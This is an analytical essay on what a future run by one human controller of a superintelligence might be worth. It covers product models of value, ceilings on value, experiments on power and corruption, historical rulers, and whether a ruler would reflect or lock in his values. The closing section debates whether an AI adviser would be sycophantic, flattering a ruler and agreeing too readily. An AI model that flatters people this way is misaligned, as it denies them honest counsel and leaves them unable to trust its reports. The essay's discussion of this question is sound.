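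Forethought's main reason for multiplying is that one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent thing. A future of happy, free clones might fall far short, and so might one of varied, happy drones engineered to be content. A person with good friends, a good job and severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best. This reasoning is persuasive for health and happiness. But the multiplying model also implies that a civilisation makes its humans' friendships worth less by treating its digital minds badly, which is less obvious.

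The model also shows how rare good futures might be. Suppose each of the five factors is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future, which is their product, averages only about 0.03. The 99.99th percentile, which is the best feasible future by Forethought's definition, is about 0.64, so a future needs a value of about half that, 0.32, to be mostly great. Roughly one in 160 futures would reach it.

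In reality, though, the factors probably aren't independent. A ruler who thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to also think carefully about population ethics. In the extreme case where all five factors always get the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great, roughly twenty times as many as with independent factors. The ruler's wisdom would then matter even more, because that one trait would determine all five scores.

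A future that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors can also rate better if we compare it with the best feasible future instead of a perfect one. If the best feasible future scored only 0.95 on each factor, its product would be 0.60. The future with ten 0.9s would then be worth 58% of that and would count as mostly great.

The most serious objection is that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so a future full of tormented digital minds gets a low score when it should score below extinction. Allowing negative factors doesn't help, because two of them would multiply to a positive score. A future that is bad overall also gets worse as it gets larger, so if Conrad's digital workers are miserable, it is better that he stays in one galaxy.

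The essays leave such futures aside, but MacAskill estimates in draft work that bad things like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. With those weights, a 9% to 20% chance of a bad future would cancel out the chance of an equally large good one. He suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities more often than they create bad things, but he is far from certain. Anyone who thinks cruelty is common among rulers should trust the product model much less.

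### Which moral views are easy to satisfy

The product model is only an illustration, and a reader could reject it, so Forethought also asks which moral views would make a mostly-great future easy to reach. It calls a view *fussy* if, without a serious effort by people to find and promote what is best, fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great by its standards. Views on which such futures are much more common are *easygoing*.

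Many people think value has no ceiling. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, then value grows in proportion to resources, and humanity must use most of the resources it can reach to achieve most of the possible value. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a common-sense utopia around one of them would achieve only about 10⁻²² of that value. On this view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction as the alternative, would be vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought admits that this can seem fanatical.

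To achieve most of the possible value, a ruler has to use every star and also find something close to the best use for them, because some uses may be far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky valued the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy at ten years of life. Forethought think both were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. But if the best use of a star is a thousand times as good as the use Ruth's settlers make of it, her universe of free and happy people scores only 0.001.

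Whether a ceiling on value solves this problem depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity makes only a tiny difference to the total. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling is practically straight over such a small range, so the second half of humanity's galaxies adds almost exactly as much value as the first half, and Conrad's single galaxy still scores next to nothing.

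Someone could instead put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and set it low enough for common-sense utopia to get near it. Awkwardly, this can lead a person to prefer one option even when another gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of value. Someone who accepts this must still decide how to count bad things.

One simple curve for the value of a future is f(x) = x / (x + 1), where x is the number of star systems full of good lives. A single star system gives half the upper limit of 1. We can apply the curve to the good and bad star systems separately, which gives f(good) − f(bad), or subtract the bad ones first, which gives f(good − bad). Ten good star systems and one bad one score 0.41 on the first method and 0.90 on the second. Five good ones and no bad ones score 0.83 on both, so this smaller future is better on the first method but worse on the second.

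The table uses the same curve and three assumptions: Conrad keeps his one galaxy entirely free of suffering, Ruth's people fill all 10²² stars but a trillionth of what they create is bad, and everyone puts the rest to the best use.

| Future | No ceiling | Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Ceiling, bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
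| Conrad's spotless galaxy | One 20-billionth | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Ruth's universe | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Ruth loses badly in the third column because a trillionth of her universe is still ten billion star systems of misery, and even one would halve the value. One star system is the same share of her universe as four millionths of a cent is of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion. So a person who counts good and bad separately can be satisfied with a small future, but only if it contains almost nothing bad.

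Only the last column describes an easygoing view, and Forethought find it strange too. On this view, a million galaxies of misery and enough happy galaxies to balance them would together be worth nothing, but adding one pleasant star system would make the total mostly great. If the badness of a future has no limit, people who hold this view may also come to favour extinction, since a small chance of a very bad future outweighs a large chance of the best one. If badness does have a limit, then in a miserable enough universe they could accept a gamble between adding more misery, however much, and adding enough good to offset the existing misery.

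So someone with an easygoing view has to subtract the bad from the good before applying a ceiling on value, set that ceiling low, and apply it only to what humanity contributes. Forethought conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. But a reader could instead reject the assumptions behind that conclusion. Preferring common-sense utopia to a gamble with everyone's life is one of the firmest moral judgements most people have, and it may be more reliable than those assumptions. Every view in the table implies something hard to believe, so a strange implication isn't enough to rule one out.

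### Choosing a ruler without knowing which view is right

Forethought also considers someone who is unsure which of three views is right and gives them equal weight. On the first view, there is no limit to how good or bad a future can be, and on the second, there is a limit to both. On the third, there is a limit only to how good it can be, so the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good.

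They apply these views to a safe option and an ambitious one, which could just as well be two rulers. The cautious ruler has a 90% chance of producing common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. The ambitious ruler has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia as bad as the worst, Forethought's example values give these results:

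| View | Cautious ruler | Ambitious ruler |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The average strongly favours the cautious ruler, but it assumes that the best feasible future is worth the same amount, 1, on every view, which Forethought think is a poor assumption. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, the discovery would have cut the weight of the first view to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

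We can instead compare the views where they agree. On the first and third views, each extra unit of suffering is as bad as the one before. If we therefore set the worst future at −10,000 on both, the best is worth 10,000 on the first view. The averages become about 167 for the cautious ruler and 1,667 for the ambitious one, so the ambitious ruler now comes out ahead by ten to one. Forethought concludes only that the more plausible methods of comparison tend to give extra influence to the view without limits.

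### A ceiling that depends on variety

MacAskill has since tried to build a better view in which value has an upper limit. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) begins with the objection that most existing theories recommend finding the single most efficient kind of happy life and copying it for ever. He thinks a universe of varied lives would be better, even if each were slightly less happy.

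MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own colour and the colours next to it. The first few experiences of a similar kind make their spot much brighter, but each further near-copy adds less. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel. In a toy version with nine colours, the value of a world with endless copies of one life can never exceed 6, while that of a varied population can approach 9. In the full version, he thinks getting close to the maximum would take "trillions of trillions" of different forms of life or experience.

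If Conrad filled the universe with copies of himself, he would realize only a small part of the possible variety of lives. A common-sense utopia would probably also leave most of that variety unrealized, because it has only a hundred billion people at a time. This upper limit on value is therefore hard to approach too, although the difficulty here is achieving enough variety.

MacAskill's biggest worry is about suffering. If near-copies of a torment also count for less and less, then once there is enough of it, one barely happy life can outweigh adding more. If they don't, small risks of enormous suffering outweigh everything again. A reader of the summary of Forethought's *The Saturation View* found a similar problem with happiness. Once enough people have felt a certain kind of bliss, giving one person the first ever taste of anything like an M&M could be better than giving that bliss to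 any number of others. MacAskill limits such cases by having copies lose value only when there are astronomically many of them, but the cases remain possible.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the attempt to calculate the best future. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill thought, and that no theorist can work this out for them beforehand. On this account, the ruler to fear is one who believes he has made that calculation, and using a better formula would not make him less dangerous.

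MacAskill is closer to the Cosmos Institute's view than the criticism suggests. He writes that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for *viatopia*, his term for a state in which many moral views can flourish and people keep their options open while they decide. But he still thinks someone could in principle compare the values of different futures from outside, which the Cosmos Institute doubts.

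A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned the point of aiming at them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare society to a ship trying to reach an island, which stands for eutopia. The commenter would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves toward better futures, since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think it will probably miss the island. A viatopia, meaning a society well placed to reach a near-best future, might satisfy both sides. The commenter's approach could fail if society becomes pleasant and nobody sees a reason to improve it further.

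### People who reject the yardstick

Some people care mainly about those who are alive now or will exist whatever we do. To them, an empty galaxy is no loss, because nobody is there to miss out. They can agree with all of Forethought's calculations and still think Conrad did well if everyone under him was happy. To show a loss, the calculations need the further premise that adding happy beings makes the world better in itself.

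A defender of the yardstick can answer that we may care both about particular people for their own sake and about how good the world is. You visit a friend in hospital because she is your friend, and you can still hope that people flourish a million years from now. This shows that the two concerns are compatible, but not how much weight the second should get. MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people living now, and says these generally favour preventing disasters over improving the distant future.

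The objection also applies only to people who are never created. If Conrad creates a trillion digital workers and neglects them, their lives go badly for them, and someone who sees no loss in lives that never exist can still object to how he treats these workers.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse considers people with more modest values. Some might want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant, without caring how much of it people use. Others might have values that take few resources to satisfy, by the standards of whoever runs the future, and could get what they want through trade. He thinks such positions are less secure than they first look but "not totally doomed". For someone with modest values, a future that scores very low on Forethought's scale can be nearly as good as possible.

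### Which ruler to prefer

An earlier forum post, which its writer has since marked "No longer endorsed", took the opposite attitude and called a merely "pretty good" future an existential catastrophe. The writer imagined a bargain in which civilisation would last ten billion years on Earth and nearly everyone would live better than anyone has so far, but people could never use resources from outside the solar system. The writer expected almost any present elite to accept, but thought wiser versions of them would probably see accepting as the worst mistake ever made.

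The post concluded that whether Google, the United States or North Korea built the superintelligence would make little difference to the chance of a near-optimal future, because none of them wants what is best. One commenter doubted that humanity would stay near Earth, since almost every vision of its future includes space. The writer replied that people who think seriously about the far future are an unusual group. A ruler who likes control also has a reason to keep everybody close, because distant colonies could change their laws before he heard about it.

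If value has no ceiling, the post is right that most rulers would score close to zero. A ruler who settles a hundred galaxies does a hundred times better than one who settles a single galaxy, but both lose nearly all the value they could have achieved. The choice of ruler matters because of the small chance that a ruler will look for the best use of the universe, or let a careful process look for it. If that chance is 2% for Ruth and 0.1% for Conrad, and success would score 1, choosing Ruth adds 0.019 to the expected value. That is a small gain, but far more than Conrad could add by settling a thousand galaxies. In MacAskill's illustrative figures, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future would score 0.1 on average. Raising that average to 0.125 would be as good as removing the entire risk of not surviving.

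Someone who puts a low ceiling on value and counts suffering separately should look for a ruler who prevents suffering, even on worlds he never visits. The one man Conrad torments would hardly affect the score, since he is about a hundred-billionth of a star system's population, but the suffering of neglected workers throughout a galaxy would ruin it. Conrad might then be a better choice than Ruth if he were tidy and incurious and she gave settlers complete freedom and never checked on them.

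Almost any kind and stable ruler will do for people who care mainly about those now alive, or who put a low limit on how good a future can be and subtract the bad before applying that limit. They have little reason to make sacrifices for a wiser ruler, but they still have every reason to avoid a cruel one. Anyone who values variety for its own sake should worry about a ruler with strong tastes, even a generous one, because he may fill the universe with what he likes. It is a separate question how many rulers would reach the best use of resources, whether by reflection or by bargaining with people who hold other values, and how few uses come close to the best does not settle it.

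## What psychology and history show about people with great power

Nearly every view of the future gives some reason to avoid a cruel ruler, so it matters how people behave when nobody can stop them. Herd thinks secure power improves people, and cousin_it thinks a large gap in power leads to abuse. Psychologists can give people a little power in a laboratory and watch what they do with it. Historians can study people who had far more power, but none was as safe or as rich as Conrad would be.

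### Students who controlled other people's pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students power over each other's earnings. In their first experiment, a random draw made 162 of the 478 participants leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice about how to divide money with followers in the same room. The selfish choices took six points from the followers for every five the leader gained, so the group ended up poorer overall.

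Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had an extra, much more selfish option. About 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option chose selfishly, compared with about 60% of those with either three followers or the extra option, and 78% of those with both.

The second experiment used 240 students, of whom 168 became leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Each leader then made fifteen decisions. Conditions stayed the same for 96 of them, but the other 72 got two more followers after the fifth decision and a very selfish option after the tenth. The table shows the points that went to the leader and to each follower.

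| Choice | One follower | Three followers | Three followers and the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 |
| Equal | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 |
| Selfish | 150 and 10 | 150 and 50 | 150 and 50 |
| Very selfish | – | – | 250 and 10 |

Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 81% of those who gained power made a selfish choice at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same.

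These figures partly reflect how the experiment defined power. A leader with three followers could gain the same 50 points while leaving each of them with 50 instead of 10, so selfishness hurt each person much less. The extra, very selfish option tripled what a leader could gain and had the bigger effect. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly five times out of five rose only from 20% to 25% with the added followers, which could be luck, but reached 39% with the extra option.

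The leaders in this experiment were quite safe, because their followers couldn't identify them or retaliate and no rival could replace them. Many acted selfishly anyway, so fear can't be the only thing that makes powerful people behave badly. But they also had money to gain, and their earnings of between $35 and $98 would matter to a student but not to Conrad. He would have their safety without their need for money, and the experiment didn't test that combination. It also can't show whether any leaders acted out of malice, because every option that hurt the followers paid the leader.

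Among leaders whose power didn't change, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly five times out of five stayed between 13% and 15%. Holding power made them neither more nor less selfish, though we can't infer much from fifteen decisions about how someone would rule for centuries.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the leaders' personalities several weeks earlier. Students who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. Testosterone, measured in saliva, made more difference. Extra power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) suggests that narcissism, especially the sense of entitlement that comes with it, may link power to corruption in people with high testosterone.

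*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that a strong "moral identity" seemed to protect people from being corrupted by power. Moral identity is how much being caring, fair or generous matters to someone's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, the researchers measured moral identity in 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates, and tested the undergraduates with a pool of 500 points that they believed they shared with others. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, which power lowered in the first group and raised in the second.

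This is encouraging for anyone hoping to choose a decent controller, but the evidence for it is weaker. To create a sense of power in the laboratory, researchers had some participants write about a time when they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Bendahan and colleagues, whose own experiment gave leaders control over real money, object to such methods because remembering power is different from having it, and because participants may guess what the researchers hope to see.

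The two results fit together if power mostly lets people do what they already wanted to do. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2013) reviews earlier research and reports that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its consequences aren't always bad because it also frees people to express themselves. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes power as freedom from depending on others, which lets people ignore others' concerns and pursue their own goals, which are often selfish.

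If that is right, power would make Ruth and Conrad behave less alike. Now they both have to obey the law and be polite to people they dislike, so their behaviour differs less than their characters do. Without those constraints, Conrad could act on every grudge and Ruth on every worry.

Neither of them would necessarily notice if they changed for the worse. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, quotes Andy Fastow, who was finance chief of Enron before the energy company collapsed after a huge accounting fraud. Fastow said he had been "kind of a hero" at work for helping the company hit its targets, and had thought he was doing a good thing.

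### What rich people give, and what people pay for power

cousin_it suggests a simpler test of human nature. If people were good enough, he argues, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness, so the historical record sets a low upper limit on how good we can expect anyone to be.

The limit still leaves room for all the generosity the optimists need. In the earlier model, where everyone already owns something, Conrad gives to a stranger only if his own wealth times the weight he puts on strangers is more than the stranger already has. If a man with $170 billion gives nothing to somebody who has $1,000, his weight on strangers must be below about six billionths. That limit is six thousand times the one trillionth that was enough for the owner of a single star to give each person nineteen times the power that all of humanity uses today. So a man who ignores homeless people now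 might still be very generous with a star, or he might have no goodwill at all, and we can't tell which from his behaviour today.

Experiments with rich people are a little more encouraging. The economists Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy had people with at least €1 million in the bank divide money with poorer strangers. The millionaires gave more than participants in any earlier study of this kind. They were more generous to strangers who had no power than to strangers who could punish an unfair offer, the reverse of what cousin_it would predict. The sums were trivial for a millionaire, so the experiment resembles Conrad's position more closely than most do, although the participants knew that researchers would see their choices.

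Some people also want power for its own sake. In a game that the economists Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman designed in 2020, a substantial fraction of players accepted less money to decide what someone else would earn. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes a later experiment based on that game, which measures, among other things, how often people buy power they don't use. Abundance wouldn't satisfy this desire, because these players already give up money for power. But people can want power over others without wanting to hurt them. Ruth might pay for it too, because she worries about what someone else would do with it.

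### How common the worst traits are

Psychologists usually estimate that about 1% of adults, or slightly fewer, are psychopaths. Psychopaths have little empathy or remorse, but they don't necessarily enjoy other people's pain.

The psychologists Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 corporate managers and professionals whose companies had chosen them for management training. About 4% scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy, several times the rate in the general population. But that was only eight people, and with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Heads of government don't take such tests, so nobody knows whether the rate is even higher among them.

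Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that leaders are especially dangerous if they combine psychopathy and sadism with narcissism and a talent for manipulation. They thought that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had such personalities. This is plausible, but it's hard to diagnose dead men fairly when we already know what they did. We also can't learn from these cases how many people with the same traits never got near power.

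The survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also asked participants whether they personally would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 7–11% said they would and also gave the other two worrying answers, "forever" and at least 1% of humanity. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 16–23% gave all three answers.

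Careless clicking can't easily explain all of this. Agreement meant choosing one of the top three points on a seven-point scale, and "forever" was the last of eleven options, so somebody answering at random would choose both about 4% of the time. But people often rush through surveys by always picking the most extreme answer, and anyone who did that here would choose both every time.

The researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of the participants, including people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave impossible birth years. The headline shares stayed about the same when the researchers included the people who had failed attention checks, but other answers changed a lot. Before filtering, a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. After filtering, a quarter said that at least 10% did.

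Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at only 0.25. On a simple reading, differences in sadism account for about 6% of the variation in these answers. Most people who want a hell are therefore probably not especially sadistic, and think its inmates would deserve it. A test that kept sadists away from a superintelligence would let many of these people through.

### A king, serf-owners and settlers

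Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where parliament, newspapers and voters could restrain him. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, with almost nobody to stop him. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber, and probably millions died.

cousin_it attributes the difference to Leopold's greater power over the Congolese, but several other things differed too. Leopold never visited the Congo, he profited from its people's labour, and he didn't think of them as his own people. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports a study of leaders and an experiment that bear on the last of these. People with power felt more responsible than people without it when they identified strongly with the group. That suggests asking whom a controller regards as "us", as well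 as how much power he has.

Herd blames the rubber trade for the atrocities in the Congo, but Leopold already had enough money when he started, and he spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments. Even if he had never stopped wanting more, a superintelligence would have made the atrocities pointless by collecting rubber more cheaply than forced labor could.

Native Americans are a closer parallel to people whom machines have made unnecessary. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need their labour, and that this didn't protect them. Settlers wanted their land, but Conrad would have a galaxy's worth, so this motive would apply only to places he particularly wanted.

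Herd's main example of abuse driven by greed and fear of ruin is Russian serfdom in its last decades. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished their owners, who also competed for status, partly through wealth. He acknowledges that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

Darya Saltykova, a rich widow near Moscow, is an example of what he might be missing. She had her serfs beaten to death, and in 1768 the authorities found her guilty of killing 38. She wasn't facing ruin, and each death lost her money. One murderer among tens of thousands of owners is consistent with Herd's view that sadism was rare, but serfs struggled to get anyone to act on complaints against their owners, so the courts probably missed most owners like her. She also had to worry about the empress, who imprisoned her for life, whereas Conrad would have nobody above him.

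Slave-owners show how easily people find moral reasons for what profits them. One forum commenter noted that Christian Europeans had been fairly hostile to enslaving fellow Christians and had little interest in Africa until they needed labourers in the Americas. They then came to believe they had a duty to convert Africans while keeping them enslaved. If profit produced that belief, a ruler who can't profit from anybody has less reason to invent such a belief. The commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that feeding useless people also takes resources and that after a few decades a ruler might find moral reasons to stop.

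### Famines and purges

India had repeated famines under British rule. The last great one killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence in 1947. cousin_it uses this as evidence that it helps to give power to the people affected by it. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that a government facing elections and a free press is under strong pressure to stop a famine. China was also free of foreign control, but its rulers faced neither voters nor critical newspapers, and tens of millions starved there between 1959 and 1961. Sen also noted that democratic India let ordinary hunger keep killing huge numbers of people, because it got less news coverage.

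The Indian case did not involve abundance. Conrad could prevent every famine with a single order, even if nobody could vote him out. But he would be free from the pressure that made Indian governments act, so his subjects would have no recourse if he never gave the order.

Herd argues that most people who died under dictators were victims of ignorance and incompetence. He thinks famines from bad management may have killed ten times as many people as malice did. Mao had sparrows killed because they ate grain, but they also ate insects, which then multiplied. A Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A superintelligence would have warned both rulers.

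*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. It excludes accidental famines because they reveal little about what rulers want. It estimates that fanatics were involved in 69% of the deaths from mass violence, and that totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% and democracies for less than 3%. Of the ten worst atrocities, it attributes only Leopold's Congo and the First World War mainly to motives other than fanaticism. The essay describes many of its classifications as debatable, and an atrocity can count as fanatical even if fear or greed also drove it.

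The two counts are compatible. If a regime caused 33 million deaths, ten times as many through incompetence as through malice, it still killed three million people on purpose. Superintelligence would prevent the deaths from incompetence but not the deliberate killing, which it would make more efficient.

Rulers have caused many deaths that they didn't seek but were willing to accept. In 1959, Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies behind China's famine. Mao dismissed him and continued them, and the famine got worse. Mao probably didn't want those people to die, but he put other things first. With abundance, he wouldn't have had to choose between steel and food, but he might still have put his pride ahead of their lives.

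Some cruelty also went beyond any practical purpose. During Stalin's Great Purge, the secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented crimes before executing them. Stalin had already beaten his main rivals for the leadership by then. Herd could answer that Stalin still felt unsafe, which is probably true. But if any cruel ruler can be called insecure, no historical example could refute the claim that security makes rulers kind.

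Korea comes closer to an experiment, because one people has lived under two governments since the mid-twentieth century. South Koreans are now more than twenty times as rich as North Koreans, nearly half of whom are malnourished. South Korea was a dictatorship during much of its rapid growth, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of ruler, and the difference for their subjects was enormous. But North Korea's leaders are poor by Conrad's standards, depend on their people's labour, and fear both invasion and revolt.

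### Rulers who didn't need their people's work

Oil can free a government from depending on its people's taxes and labour, somewhat as a superintelligence would. In a forum exchange about AI and democracy, one commenter pointed out that Norway got rich from oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian. He expected it to stay democratic and share the money well even if oil made up 95% of its economy. Another commenter thought Nigeria and Congo were more typical. The first replied that he meant only countries that were already rich democracies when they found oil, and conceded that this left him with one example. Norwegians can also still vote out a government that keeps the money.

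Autocracies funded by oil and gas are better evidence of how a single controller might behave. In Qatar, the ruling family gives citizens free health care, free schooling and well-paid public jobs, but little say in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family grew very rich while most people stayed poor. Both families could live on oil and gas revenue, but they treated their people very differently.

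Qatar has far more gas per citizen, so generosity required less sacrifice there, as the argument from abundance predicts. It also has many more migrant workers than citizens, and for years they couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission. The rulers were much less generous to these workers, including those who built the stadiums, than to the people they regarded as their own.

Neither family was as secure as Conrad would be. Both had to worry about coups, and gifts to citizens are one way to prevent them. A superintelligence would also remove practical motives for kindness, along with the motives for cruelty that Herd points to. Rulers built hospitals because they needed healthy soldiers, and put up with critics because they needed educated workers. We have seldom seen how rulers treat people when they have neither kind of motive.

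A few clear cases wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose history included ten rulers with machines like Conrad's, and all ten had been kind. The next one could still have a one in four chance of being cruel, because at that rate ten kind rulers in a row would turn up about 6% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1%, we would need about 300 kind rulers and no cruel ones. History has no such rulers, so Herd's range of 1–10% and the more pessimistic guesses depend mostly on what each writer believes about ordinary people.

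## Whether a ruler would reflect, and what the AI adviser would say

Habryka's argument about Putin depends on what Putin would want after a great deal of thought, so it requires somebody to actually do that thinking. Suppose Conrad would be ashamed of his grudges if he examined his life honestly for fifty years. If he spends those years enjoying himself instead, he will still hold the grudges, and his subjects will have to live with them.

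### Why he might never start

Herd expects a ruler to make his long-term decisions after decades or centuries of talking to an honest superintelligence and to other people. A critic commenting on the debate replied that comfort makes people complacent, because moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings that people didn't choose. Some people in richer generations have devoted their leisure to becoming better people, as someone living centuries ago might have expected, but many try entertainment and shopping first and work on themselves only when those stop distracting them. Conrad's machines could supply distractions that never lose their effect.

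Conrad could avoid the discomfort by asking his AI to make him wiser as painlessly as possible. The request would take one sentence, but the critic thinks it would never occur to most people. The critic also imagines a three-year-old overlord who gets whatever he asks for, meets no difficulty he hasn't requested, and keeps a three-year-old's brain unless he asks for a better one. The example shows that time alone doesn't make anyone mature, though the comparison is a little unfair to Conrad, who is already an adult and knows that other people have feelings.

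Some people wouldn't want the results of reflection even if they could have them without any effort. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind either, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would not have seen why online privacy matters. A superintelligence would be a far better teacher than we would be to the priest, but Conrad would still have to listen. One commenter under Habryka's post thought narcissists would find reflection painful and seek more and more admiration instead, while believing they were becoming more reflective.

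The critic took Herd to be relying on Conrad having forever to ask for wisdom, however unlikely he is to ask on any given day. But Conrad might first make some other request that stops him from ever asking for it.

### A race between two events

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Each year, as long as neither has happened yet, Conrad begins sound reflection at rate e and irreversibly fixes his present values at rate d. The chance that neither has happened by year t is exp(−(e + d)t). Multiplying this by e and adding up over all future time gives

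chance that reflection comes first = e / (e + d)

| Reflection rate (e) | Fixing rate (d) | Chance that reflection comes first | Average wait for either event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 91% | 91 years |
| 1% a year | 5% a year | 17% | 17 years |
| 0.01% a year | 0.001% a year | 91% | 9,100 years |
| 0.01% a year | 0 | 100% | 10,000 years |

If Conrad never fixes his values, he will reflect eventually, however lazy he is. Otherwise, the chance that he reflects before fixing them depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and a longer life doesn't improve it. The rates themselves do affect how long everyone has to wait. The first and third rows both give 91%, but in the third row people live under Conrad's unexamined values for about nine thousand years.

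The model assumes constant rates, but the critic argues that comfort would make e fall. Suppose e starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years as Conrad settles into his pleasures. The chance that he ever reflects is only about 51%, even if he never fixes anything. The fixing rate may also be highest at the start, when he still fears a coup. If he has a 50% chance of binding himself in his first few weeks, the 91% in the top row falls to 45%.

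### Whether rulers bind themselves

Herd thinks people don't usually prevent themselves from changing their minds later, and that a ruler with secure power is unlikely to do so because he would be giving up freedom. That seems right about ordinary tastes. Conrad likes winning, but he has no reason to make sure he will still like it in a thousand years.

People may be less willing to reconsider their deepest convictions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it, and a party loyalist might do the same to prove his loyalty. Someone who is sure of being right may even think it reckless to stay open to persuasion, because they could later become a fascist. Ruth might bind herself for this reason,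 so a conscientious ruler could have a higher d than a frivolous one.

A ruler can also lock in the future without altering his own mind. He could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and put that AI in charge of the police and the army. If he stored copies of the AI in several places and regularly reloaded the original to check its successors, the constitution could last indefinitely. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever people dispute the meaning of the US Constitution. Conrad might want such a system only to prevent a coup, or to stop anyone from tricking him into giving a disastrous order. But if he left himself no way to amend the constitution, he couldn't change it even if he later became wiser. Some binding commitments would still be good for his subjects. For example, a binding order to protect their homes would leave everything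 else open.

Lock-in can also happen without a single dramatic decision. Forethought imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Suppose the risk of losing power is 20% in the first period and halves in each one after that. They would have about a 65% chance of never losing it, although their original plan covered only a decade. They might at first protect only their positions and later protect particular laws too. They could still change their minds at every stage, but if they never did, the result for their subjects would be the same as if the leaders had locked in their rule from the start.

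Earlier rulers tried to entrench their views too. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Elizabeth could reverse the policy because Mary had died. Herd's argument requires rulers to live for a very long time so that they can improve, but if a ruler doesn't improve, a long life also delays any successor who might reverse their policies.

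Conrad could also lower e by accident. Herd expects criticism to help the ruler grow, but Forethought thinks a future dictator's subjects would probably support him because somebody had designed them to. Nobody would then be left to criticize Conrad or make him justify his views. His AI might be the only one who could tell him that he was wrong.

### Whether the adviser would tell him

Herd admits that current AI models are highly sycophantic, meaning they flatter people and agree too readily. He expects this to fade because inventing things and planning at a superhuman level require a system to separate truth from imagination. He thinks a superintelligence that flattered people without knowing it would be a weak one. But cousin_it expects rulers to reject any adviser that second-guesses them. He thinks a ruler with a yes-man AI would probably drift towards self-importance and come to see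 other people as less real.

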